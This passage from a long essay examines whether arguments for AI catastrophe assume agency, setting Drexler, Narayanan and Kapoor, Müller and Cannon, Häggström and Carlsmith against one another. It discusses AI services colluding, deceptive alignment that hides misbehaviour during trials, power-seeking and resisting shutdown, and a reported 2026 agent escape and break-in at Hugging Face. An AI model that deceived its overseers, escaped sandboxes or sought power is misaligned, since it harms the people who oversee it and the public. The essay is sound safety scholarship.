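Drexler argues that these systems need not form a general agent together, even if none of them is one alone. He reports that people in informal discussions of AI safety widely assumed they would, and calls the case for this "extraordinarily weak". He is willing to treat each service as a rational agent for the sake of argument, because trivially simple systems can meet the usual conditions for rationality. It still doesn't follow that the group has one set of preferences. There is no standard way to combine the preferences of different agents, and game theory shows that rational agents can reach a result when another would have suited all of them better. A client can also consult a proposer and its critic separately, which would make no sense if they were one agent.

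A more difficult worry is that the systems might collude against their users. Drexler argues that collusion is easier when there are few participants, they have similar histories and objectives, and they deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do. Collusion is harder when there are many different systems, each one decides once without remembering earlier cases, and a single honest critic can expose the rest. He thinks developers would have practical reasons to prefer the second arrangement, since varied proposers and critics give better answers.

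They may also have reasons to prefer the first. Running many copies of one good model is convenient, but the copies have the same training history. If the proposer and the critics of our footbridge are all copies, and they share notes between projects, several of Drexler's safeguards are gone. The services model makes independent checks possible, but somebody has to decide to pay for them.

Drexler thinks good intentions can still lead to the wrong result. He says there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that services working together could develop agent-like behavior that nobody intended. But he rejects the claim that a diffuse system of services would turn itself into an agent *in order to* gain resources. That claim is circular, because only an agent does things in order to gain resources. The world economy already tends to protect itself, improve its technology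 and acquire resources, though nobody thinks it has a will. He calls such tendencies tropisms, like plants growing toward light. His objection seems right, but agency could also arise without any plan, as it did when animals evolved, and Drexler names that as a real concern.

In the comments on Alexander's *Book Review*, two readers debated how this might happen. One, posting as kenny, worried about a translation service that keeps training on new conversations, because its output would affect what people write next and therefore its later training. If its model of the world came to include itself, he thought, the service would be much closer to an agent. The other, davidscottkrueger, who was studying the question for a PhD, answered that a system able to influence its future input doesn't necessarily have an incentive to do so. Developers can build "myopic" systems, whose objective covers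 only the result of the present step, so they have no incentive to shape later ones. He still considered accidental agency important, though at that point only hypothetical.

### What evolution selects for, and what training selects for

In January 2026 Drexler published *The Resource Frame*, a heavily revised essay on the same theme. He prefers to treat AI as a resource, a pool of capabilities that people can organize in different ways. He argues mainly against what he calls the creature frame, the expectation that any really intelligent system will have its own goals, try to preserve itself and resist restrictions. This expectation comes easily because every intelligent thing we know of has been an animal.

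Drexler's argument starts from the rule that a process preserves whatever it selects for. Natural selection works on whole organisms. All of an animal's ancestors survived long enough to reproduce, so the need to stay alive shaped everything else about it, including its intelligence. In AI development, by contrast, training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors on training tasks. Researchers keep the network designs and training methods that produce useful systems. A system never has to keep itself in existence to be selected. Even a half-trained model that performs badly provides information about how to improve it, whereas an animal that dies young passes nothing on.

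Drexler concludes from this that a drive to survive won't appear by default as the foundation of an AI system the way it did in animals. He says AI systems can and do behave in goal-directed ways, but he calls this "contingent agency" because it depends on particular choices about training and design. Language models can also pick up goals by imitation, since they learn from text by people who wanted to stay alive and get ahead. He considers such patterns easier to change than basic drives because they depend on context.

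This is a good reply to anyone who expects AI to want to survive because animals do, but a weaker one to Bostrom, who derived self-preservation from final goals without mentioning evolution. Drexler accepts Bostrom's reasoning but insists on its condition that the system must act on final goals, not merely reason about them. He writes, "Many discussions drop this condition".

Drexler's comparison with domestic animals can also be used both for and against his case. Breeders select dogs for usefulness to people, much as developers select AI systems, and the resulting animals would do badly in the wild. But a sheepdog is plainly an agent, which people bred to pursue a goal because that made it useful to them. Breeders also started with wolves, which already had goals, while AI training usually starts with random numbers, so the comparison doesn't show how often selection for usefulness will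 produce agents.

In a footnote, Drexler argues that defining intelligence as goal achievement is too narrow, because writing an insightful answer to a prompt surely counts as intelligent. He then adds, "These definitional debates don't matter here." He is asking what else must be true of an extremely capable system, and the answer is the same whether or not we call the system intelligent. So his criticism in *The Resource Frame* is of an unstated premise, and it doesn't depend on anyone having defined intelligence badly.

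### Alexander's doubts and later systems

Alexander was sympathetic to the services picture. He wrote in his *Book Review* that evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, while people built the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines. But he had three doubts about whether intelligence would divide as easily.

Some tasks, such as planning a defense against nuclear attack, offer few past examples to learn from. People handle them with common sense, which seems to come from knowing a little about thousands of subjects. Drexler agrees that some services need very broad knowledge, and says that even translation does, because translating a chemistry textbook well takes some chemistry. But he denies that broad knowledge turns a service into an agent, since a translator that knows all of chemistry still takes in text and puts out text.

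Alexander also wondered whether agents might be easier to train than services. One way to get a good general reasoner would be to let AI systems practice in simulated worlds, a process like the one that gave humans their drives. Drexler allows that humanlike learning may be essential for general intelligence, but replies that curiosity and imagination can produce skills without producing life goals. He grants that this sort of training "brings unique risks".

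Alexander was still unsure whether thinking can be separated from agency. People constantly choose what to look at, which books to read and whose advice to seek. AI systems had so far solved hard problems without doing this in an agentic way, but he didn't know whether that could continue. Yudkowsky and Soares later made a similar point when they described choosing what to think about as a kind of steering. Drexler can answer that a system may direct its attention during a task without wanting anything afterward. This is plausible for short tasks but less obviously right for long ones.

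Language models have since supported part of Drexler's picture. They have very broad knowledge, and in a plain chat window they apply it only when somebody asks, which he calls "responsive agency". Developers typically release a model with fixed parameters and run many copies on demand, so a model can be competent at a task without learning as it works, much as he described. In *The Resource Frame* he also points to the spread of compound systems, which combine several models with search tools and ordinary software.

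AI systems have turned out less specialized than Drexler expected. In 2019 Alexander saw no reason to write a single AI that both translates languages and plays Go. Today one language model can translate a contract, write software and plan a marketing campaign. Generality doesn't make the model an agent, since a developer could use it inside each of the footbridge services. But it removes one of the safeguards in the report. Drexler had expected abilities far from a system's task to be "reliably absent", as theorem proving would be from a vision system. A general model assigned to translation still has its other abilities.

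In the 2026 essay, Drexler instead says that the systems that carry out plans should have scopes "bounded in authority and resources, not capability". A translation service would then be safe because its operator gives it no bank account and no control over other machines, even though it might know how to use them. Operators can change such permissions much faster than they can train a new ability into a specialized system.

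This also affects his forecast that superintelligent-level services will, or readily could, come before superintelligent-level agents. If every ability needed its own system, people would have a wide range of services, including ones for security, long before anyone could assemble a general agent. With a general model, a developer can make an agent by adding tools and a software loop, even while many of those services are still missing. Today's coding agents show that developers can do this before the services are finished. They don't refute the forecast, because it concerns much more capable systems.

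## Narayanan and Kapoor's case that intelligence is confused with power

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, argues that reliance on the word "intelligence" has muddled two separate things, capability and power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that AI systems must therefore gain enough power to cause a catastrophe. Their whole case rests on this distinction, and by 2026 Drexler was relying on it too. Because he could no longer count on limits to an AI system's capabilities, he relied on limits to what operators let it do.

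### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". They never define capability outright, but they use the word for how well a system can carry out tasks. Suppose two copies of an AI system are equally skilled at moving money between bank accounts, and a company gives one of them a password. The copies have the same capability, but only the one with the password has power over the money.

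Capability and power aren't always this easy to separate. The ability to change one's environment is itself a kind of capability, and some skills, such as breaking into computers, consist of gaining unauthorized access.

Narayanan and Kapoor reach the distinction between intelligence and power by criticizing a familiar chart that ranks species by intelligence and shows AI passing humans. They object that intelligence isn't well defined as a comparison between species, and that nobody can measure it on a single scale. More importantly, they think the chart tracks the wrong property. People today are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because of their knowledge, tools and technology. They write that in this sense, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology.

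This comparison shows that people with the same brains can have very little power or a great deal of it, so intelligence alone isn't enough. But because it compares people with other people, it holds intelligence roughly fixed and can't show what more intelligence would do. Chimpanzees have had as much time as humans and haven't developed similar technology, which suggests that differences in intelligence matter too. Software can also use many of the tools that made people powerful.

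### Whether "superintelligence" means anything

Narayanan and Kapoor say the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent. They compare AI with a person aided by AI, rather than with an unaided person, because humans use tools and make other intelligences part of their own thinking. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than the aided person.

That is close to being true by definition, because any improvement in the AI also improves the pair. It is also weaker evidence of human control than it seems, as their own example of chess shows. They concede that when a person and a chess computer play as a team, the person can hardly do better than defer to the computer. The team is then as strong as the computer, but the person only approves its moves. To know who is in control, we need to know whether that person could recognize a bad move, and in chess they mostly couldn't.

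Narayanan and Kapoor think chess is unusual because computers win at it through speed, which they say matters in few real-world tasks. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and leave people in charge of the whole. In many other areas, they think people already perform about as well as randomness allows. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They don't think a test in which an AI persuaded people to give a £20 bonus to charity shows persuasion against self-interest, because people often give to charity anyway.

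The longest reply is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by Scott Alexander and colleagues on the team that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very fast. To answer the charge of incoherence, they borrow from a 2017 joke paper that applies the usual arguments against superintelligence to size, and concludes that no machine could be larger than a human. Whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person depends on whether we compare height, weight or volume, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. Likewise, there may be no fact about whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew.

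A concept can be vague in close cases and still be useful in extreme ones. This answers the objection that intelligence has no single scale, but not the claim that power is what matters. Alexander and his colleagues aren't sure how much depends on the dispute, since Narayanan and Kapoor discuss dangerously capable systems anyway.

Alexander and his colleagues reply that people have repeatedly raised what looked like the human limit on forecasting. In 1980 an observer might have put it at the level of professional pundits. By 2010 the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found individual "superforecasters" who did better, and organized teams with better tools later did better still. Alexander and his colleagues admit that forecasting may be near some real maximum, but they see no reason why that maximum should be at the current human level. This seems right, because evolution didn't select people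 for their ability to predict elections.

### Why deployers would keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor restate the worry about AI as the claim that growing capability gives AI systems more power, which leads to loss of control. People who fear superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can stop very capable systems from gaining power, so they work on alignment, which means making systems act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent more capable systems from gaining power.

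Narayanan and Kapoor propose controlling AI with methods that engineers already use elsewhere, rather than having a person approve every action. Requiring approval for everything would lose most of the benefit of automation, and reviewers would either approve actions without checking them or lose out to less careful competitors. With the existing methods, auditors can check a system before release, and monitors can alert a person when it behaves unexpectedly. Circuit breakers stop it automatically at a set threshold. Under the security rule of "least privilege", a system gets only the access its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a growing part of human work, mainly because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth buying.

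Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is self-driving cars, where they think safety helped cause success. Waymo had a strong safety culture and leads on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license and fell behind, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. They leave Tesla's case open. Four companies are a small sample, and a car crash is easy to trace to the car. They say social media went the other way because it is hard to prove what harm a recommendation algorithm did. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, a large omission for an argument about who will hand power to machines.

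The AI Futures Project objects that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. Hospitals were slow to adopt software for predicting sepsis, but one study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without any institution deciding that they should. A doctor who consults a chatbot still makes the decision, so this isn't yet a transfer of control. But it shows that a technology can be used in important decisions without passing the tests an institution would have set.

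### The paperclip example and what testing can catch

In a well-known thought experiment, an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that no organization would give such a system the chance. A system has to perform reliably where less is at stake, and then behave appropriately as the stakes rise, before it gets access to consequential decisions. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

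This is a good answer for a system that misunderstands instructions. Suppose the robot does something alarming on one errand in twenty. Its chance of completing 100 trial errands without incident is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so its owners will almost certainly find the problem. But a system that behaves well because it is waiting for more power would complete all 100 without incident. Bostrom's agents could do this, since they may understand what people want and still pursue something else.

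Narayanan and Kapoor discuss this possibility, usually called deceptive alignment, and accept that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models. They call it an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help detect deception, and defenses outside the model remain if these methods miss it. These are reasonable grounds for hope, but they are different from the argument about adoption. If a system can tell trials from real use, its good record in trials is weak evidence of how it will behave outside them, and safety depends on how well the detection methods work.

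They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth, until better measurements settled the matter. They contrast this with nuclear war, where they think the uncertainty is about how events will unfold. The AI Futures Project replies that unknown facts could be decisive in both cases, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan or whether future AI systems will behave like agents. Here, at least, prominent defenders of the argument for catastrophe treat agency as an open factual question, which they couldn't do if they thought it followed from the meaning of "intelligence".

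### How this differs from the charge about goals

Drexler accepts that AI will be extremely capable but denies that it must be an agent. Narayanan and Kapoor also question whether capable AI must be an agent. They reject the idea of AI as an agent that determines its own future, and say that people who worry about misalignment often presume systems will act without human oversight. But they base this on how organizations deploy technology, and don't argue that anyone has defined intelligence as achieving goals.

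Narayanan and Kapoor's distinctive objection would stand even if arguments for AI catastrophe did not assume agency by defining intelligence as goal achievement. Suppose a defender of these arguments drops the word "intelligence" and produces good evidence that companies will build very capable agents with long-range goals. A critic of the definition would have nothing left to object to, but Narayanan and Kapoor could still ask how those agents would get enough power to threaten anyone.

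Narayanan and Kapoor allege a confusion over a word, which can be stated as an equivocation. "Superintelligent" might mean "better than people at nearly every task" in a premise and "able to overpower people" in the conclusion. Some popular versions of the argument may well make this mistake. Bostrom, however, connects the two meanings through instrumental convergence, since very capable agents would have reason to seek power and would presumably be good at getting it.

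That connection holds only for agents, so the dispute about power depends on the dispute about agency. People might give too much power to a system without goals, but if a system has goals, its operators have to keep it from gaining power that it may be seeking.

### Whether AI can acquire power nobody gave it

Most of the controls in *AI as Normal Technology* apply to power that people give AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention an agent that "escapes" and copies itself, and rely on the same outside defenses against it, such as better cybersecurity. So the disagreement is about how much power a system could take before those defenses stopped it.

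A system can sometimes gain access without being given it. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* describes how, in July 2026, an agent running on OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in happened during a test, so the rule that a system must earn trust before deployment offered no protection. But access to one company's systems is very far from control over humanity's future, and the incident doesn't show that an agent could use the first to gain the second.

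The AI Futures Project expects ordinary controls to fail against much more capable systems. Alexander and his colleagues borrow a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who says that a good password will stop any attacker except Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, which nothing will stop. They point out that intelligence agencies use computer security but also try to make sure that their own staff aren't working for the enemy, and they treat alignment as the equivalent for AI.

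The analogy depends on the assumption that AI will become an adversary of that strength. Alexander and his colleagues expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to pass the level at which controls work. They agree that control is valuable before then, and that it might work indefinitely if AI stayed limited and "unagentic". The two camps wrote a joint article on their common ground for the magazine *Asterisk* in 2025. Still, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) has a section on why a middle ground is hard to find.

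### What they changed in 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan had long argued that AI agents are less reliable than their test scores suggest. In February they co-wrote a paper that proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). In May they and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. But they accepted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

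The same month they answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI looks like a normal technology in its effect on jobs but not in its risks. Cars changed the world, he writes, but they didn't turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he worries that AI develops dangerous abilities its developers don't anticipate. Developers mostly test for abilities they have thought of, so their tests can miss these. Narayanan and Kapoor responded that governments should strengthen society's defenses before restricting what companies may release. They also stressed that attackers can do harm without waiting for organizations to adopt AI. They meant human attackers, but the point applies equally to an agent that breaks into computers on its own.

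Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) gave their fullest reassessment in September, after that summer's incidents, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They write that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, as opposed to deployment, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They say they also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas, such as cybersecurity, while remaining weak in others.

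These admissions weaken the part of their 2025 argument that relied on incentives. They argued then that people could keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, mostly through market forces. Now they say that controlling agents is not a solved problem and will stay possible only with enough investment. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

Kapoor and Narayanan still distinguish capability from power and prefer control to alignment. They believe that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and they reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic. They would rather identify specific dangers, including the urgent one of cyberattacks, and defend against each. They also take the incidents as support for their view that AI risks grow gradually, because the agents were bad at hiding their tracks and people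 noticed them long before they could do serious harm. The incidents do give that view some support, but we only know about the ones that somebody detected, and a more capable agent might leave less to find.

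## Müller and Cannon's case that the argument uses two meanings of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people slide from one meaning of "superintelligent" to another. The philosophers Müller and Cannon make a similar complaint about "intelligence", but they write the argument for catastrophe out as premises and a conclusion, so a reader can check where the meaning changes. In their version it has two premises:

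1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI is an existential risk, meaning that it could end the human species.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. They object that this makes the argument invalid.

### General and instrumental intelligence

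The first premise, that AI with superhuman intelligence may be coming, is believable because we imagine something like a human mind, only much better. Müller and Cannon call this general intelligence. The second premise, that intelligence is compatible with any goal, is believable because it concerns instrumental intelligence, their name for what Bostrom describes as skill at finding means to ends. On these readings, the premises are about different kinds of intelligence, so nothing follows from them about the goals of the AI that may be coming.

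A defender might answer that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon find that plausible but say it doesn't help, because orthogonality would then hold only for the instrumental part of the AI's intelligence, and the rest might still lead the AI to give up a terrible goal.

To repair the argument, a defender has to use one meaning throughout. Suppose both premises are about general intelligence. A person brought up to count grains of sand could come to see this as a waste of a life, and a superintelligent AI should be at least as good at that kind of reflection. To keep the second premise, the defender has to say one of four things about the AI:

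- (I) It can't reflect on its goals.
- (II) It can, but it doesn't.
- (III) It reflects on its goals but never revises them.
- (IV) It revises its goals but doesn't act on the new ones.

Müller and Cannon reply that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, so a defender would need substantial new arguments to show that a superintelligent AI wouldn't.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first premise becomes doubtful. A chess program looks for good moves, and to become dangerous it would have to notice that it runs on a computer, that the computer needs electricity and that people control the supply. Müller and Cannon describe this as moving to a wider "frame". They say an AI that threatened humanity would have to think like a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war, rather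 than like a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow an order.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the difficulty with "AlphaGo+++", an imaginary superintelligent Go player. The argument for catastrophe requires it to realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing everyone would improve its chances, but never to realize that killing everyone is bad, that promises are worth keeping, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. They think the line between these two groups of thoughts is arbitrary, and ask why an AI that can work out what is relevant to winning wouldn't also consider whether winning is worth it.

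### Häggström's reply

Two months later the mathematician Olle Häggström defended the argument in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He holds that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He can't think of any part of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal, so he proposes to treat all intelligence as instrumental. Even a thorough knowledge of ethics could help a paperclip-making AI, for instance in winning people's trust.

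Of the four possibilities, Häggström rejects (I) because a superintelligent AI can by definition do any thinking that people can do. He leaves (II) open, since how often an AI reflects on its final goals may depend on its design. He also rejects (IV), because he uses "goal" to mean whatever an AI acts to achieve, and he bases his defence on (III).

Suppose an AI's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it considers whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for "better" is the number of paperclips. If it expects a million paperclips from keeping its goal and a thousand from switching, it will keep its goal.

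The same reasoning can also lead the AI to change its goal. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maker and threatens to destroy it, along with every paperclip the captor finds. If the paperclip maker adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems instead, the captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip maker switches because doing so leads to more paperclips, not because it has discovered a worthier goal.

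In the case of AlphaGo+++, Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a statement from being able to conclude that it is true. He argues that the AI can consider anything people can, but that more intelligence makes a system less likely to believe falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then the statement "killing everyone is bad" is also false if killing everyone doesn't change the number of wins.

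This reply works only if the AI's own goal determines what "bad" means, and Müller and Cannon have no reason to grant that. A simpler reply is that the orthogonality thesis is about goals, not beliefs. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, points out that a superintelligence could write the best ethics papers in the world and have no motive to act on them. Likewise, it might be able to reconsider its goals but not want to change them.

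Müller and Cannon seem to have read more into the orthogonality thesis than it contains. They invited criticism on the forum LessWrong under the title *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, and said in the discussion that they took the thesis to imply that an agent can't consider whether a world with more pleasure is better than one with more pain. A reader replied that agents can consider whatever they like without being moved by it. That reading is correct and removes most of the supposed conflict between general intelligence and orthogonality.

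But people do seem to change their final goals. Bostrom suggests this may often be because we don't know precisely what those goals are. Dung compares final goals to basic drives, since people don't revise their goal of breathing or eating, though hunger strikers are a possible counterexample. He also says that intelligence and goals might be independent in AI even if they aren't in humans.

### Whether an agent must protect its goal

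Häggström's treatment of (III) assumes that an agent would go against its own goal by giving it up. Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler deny this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025). An agent is instrumentally rational if it takes suitable means to the goals it has. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it never fails to take the means to a goal it has at the time. They claim only that dropping a goal wouldn't be instrumentally irrational, not that AI systems will do so.

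In the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, one critic used the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows that she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button that preserves it. According to the paper, she can leave the button alone without being irrational on either day, because on the second day she no longer wants a blue wall. The critic replied that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall blue at that moment and is choosing something that will prevent it.

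The critic seems right about any agent that judges the future by its present goal. But an agent might not work that way. Another commenter contrasted two rules, which in words are:

- Choose the future that scores best by the goal I have now.
- Choose the future that scores best, at each moment, by whatever goal I have at that moment.

An agent that follows the first rule will normally protect its goal, while one that follows the second would rewrite its goal into something trivially easy if it could. Both have goals, so having a goal doesn't guarantee that an agent will protect it. Rhyss accepted that there could be other reasons to expect AI systems to keep their goals, such as how people build them, but pointed out that these would be less informative about a superintelligence very unlike today's systems.

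### The gap that moral realism leaves

Häggström admits that his reasoning could fail if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and anyone who learns them is compelled to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it holds, a superintelligent paperclip maker would presumably give up its goal.

Häggström is sceptical of this combination, though he doesn't claim to have refuted it. He concludes that it makes catastrophe less likely but doesn't rule it out. Even if the combination holds, it might not protect us. Bostrom has discussed the possibility that the true morality demands as much pleasure as possible, in which case a perfectly moral AI might replace people with something better at feeling pleasure. Müller and Cannon also think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, but they don't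 endorse that view.

The last of the three claims is a version of moral internalism, the view that sincere moral judgements motivate the person who makes them. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 41% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned toward internalism, and 65% accepted or leaned toward moral realism. But he argues that internalism can't provide what the tall order needs. A strict internalist can accept that a professor could explain morality brilliantly and feel no pull to follow it, but would deny that she was making genuine moral judgements. Likewise, if an AI said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist would conclude that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung remarks is not comforting.

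Bostrom's own answer is less satisfactory. He says that even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, an agent could be excellent at means-ends reasoning and still lack some faculty needed to understand them. This protects the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence. But an AI without that faculty would be worse than people at ethics, and Bostrom's 2014 definition allows a superintelligence few such weaknesses. He can treat ethics as an exception, but Müller and Cannon's objection that the argument uses two meanings of intelligence still has some force here.

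Some critics deny that intelligence can be separated from values at all. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. It argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence is bound up with values from the start. That may be true of organisms, but developers choose what an AI system learns, and the system may have no survival needs, so the same link might not exist.

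### Where agency enters the repaired argument

On LessWrong, Müller and Cannon gave a more formal version of the argument. Its first premise is that if there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent AI that is out of human control and can have any goals, then there is an existential risk. Its second premise is that there is such a prospect, and it concludes that there is such a risk. If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout, and the other words also keep their meanings, the argument is valid. The remaining question is where, if anywhere, it assumes that the AI is an agent.

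**A superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect.** On the instrumental reading, this could be a planner that works only on goals its users type in, so it needn't be an agent. But both Häggström and his opponents also quote Russell's definition, which says an entity is intelligent to the extent that it is likely to achieve "what it wants". Taken literally, this definition makes the AI an agent, so the first clause already assumes agency.

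The clause "It is out of human control" is where the argument usually assumes agency without stating it. Müller and Cannon explain the clause by saying that entities more intelligent than humans are hard to control, which makes sense if the entity is already acting on its own and might resist. A planner that does nothing between requests doesn't need to be restrained. A LessWrong reader raised a different problem with the clause. Müller and Cannon had meant that superintelligent AI would *definitely* escape control, and the reader objected that most people who worry about AI claim only that it *could*. Müller and Cannon conceded that the stronger claim might not be necessary.

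**It can have any goals.** This clause presupposes that the AI is an agent, because Bostrom's orthogonality thesis covers only agents. The word "can" also makes it easy to confuse possibility with likelihood, as *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* describes, so the argument could still equivocate after we have fixed the meaning of "intelligence".

**Such an AI would be an existential risk.** This if-then premise depends on instrumental convergence, or some other reason why an AI with an arbitrary goal would harm people, which the two-premise version leaves out. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin supposes that intelligent agents could have any goals and argues that Bostrom's convergence argument still needs an account of what "promoting" a goal means. Even with such an account, the convergence argument would apply only to systems that have goals to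 promote.

Häggström doesn't argue that superintelligent AI will be an agent. His main example begins with an AI already programmed to maximize paperclips, and his Go player cares only about winning. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the paperclip maker couldn't recognize a worthier goal and switch to it, he answered that this would contradict the assumption that its goal was paperclips. He later admits "a bit of circularity", because he had assumed that stable final goals are possible, and the tall order would undermine that assumption. His admission leaves open whether anyone will build an AI with such a goal. So the agency comes from how he describes his examples, not from the definition of intelligence.

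The best reply to Müller and Cannon is that knowing something is different from being motivated by it, but this also applies to the thoughts that are supposed to make an AI dangerous. AlphaGo+++ could know that it can't win if someone turns it off, and do nothing about it. Intelligence alone gives it no more reason to guard its power supply than to keep its promises. It would have a reason to act only if it were trying to bring about wins in the world, rather than just choosing good moves when asked.

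Müller and Cannon nearly raise this point. While discussing weakness of will, they mention that an AI might lack motivation altogether and ask whether it would then be an existential risk, but they don't pursue the question. Elsewhere they write about superintelligent agents, as Häggström does, so he had little reason to defend the assumption that a superintelligent AI would be an agent. Jebari and Lundborg, in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, observe that people concerned about existential risk often assume a very intelligent AI will also be a general agent, able to act in many different contexts.

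A defender can make the assumption explicit by adding a premise that some superintelligent AI will be an agent with a lasting final goal. Neither meaning of "intelligence" makes that premise true, so it needs evidence about how people build AI. Dung offers some, noting that developers train most leading systems partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results. He thinks the reward determines the system's final goal, in a modest sense of "goal" that describes patterns of behaviour. But he adds that systems trained only on examples with correct answers may not have goals.

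## The reply that agency is a separate, stated premise

Some defenders include a premise about agency from the start. The clearest example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith uses "intelligence" for a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and remembering. He says in a footnote that he doesn't mean "optimization power" or "achieving objectives", and that readers who dislike the word can substitute the list of abilities. His argument therefore hardly changes if a reader replaces "intelligent" with "capable" throughout. Planning is on the list, but being good at planning is different from having plans to carry out, and Carlsmith treats agency separately.

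### Carlsmith's three properties

His argument is about AI systems that have three properties at once:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that give real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it has objectives, uses a model of the world to work out how to reach them, and carries out the resulting plans.
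- Strategic awareness: the models it plans with are accurate enough to represent what would happen if it gained or kept power over people and its surroundings.

Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". A strategically aware system could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use that prediction in its plans.

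A system can have one of these properties without the others. AlphaGo counts as an agentic planner because it uses a model of the game to choose moves, but its model covers only the Go board, so it has no strategic awareness. Writing an excellent business plan on request doesn't make a language model an agentic planner. It would have to write the plan to promote some objective of its own.

A system can qualify as an agentic planner even if it has an objective only while it works on a task, or if it can only answer questions. Its parts needn't be agentic planners either. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive with several programs. One proposes strategies, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of people would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen strategy into tasks. None of the programs has the objective of raising earnings,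 but the whole system does, because somebody designed it that way. Drexler's footbridge services differ because city officials choose the design. If the city automated that choice too, the services together might qualify as an agentic planner.

Carlsmith doesn't fully trust these concepts, and lists "muddyness about abstractions in this vicinity" among his top candidates for how arguments like his might mislead.

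### The six premises and their probabilities

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the premises before it are true. All the premises concern the period up to 2070.

| Premise | Probability in 2021 |
|---|---|
| It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% |
| There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
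| Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% |
| Some of this power-seeking will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5.1%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. He never put much weight on the exact figures, and found that low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%. The figures are one person's judgements from before today's coding agents existed, so they are more useful for showing how the argument works than for estimating the danger now.

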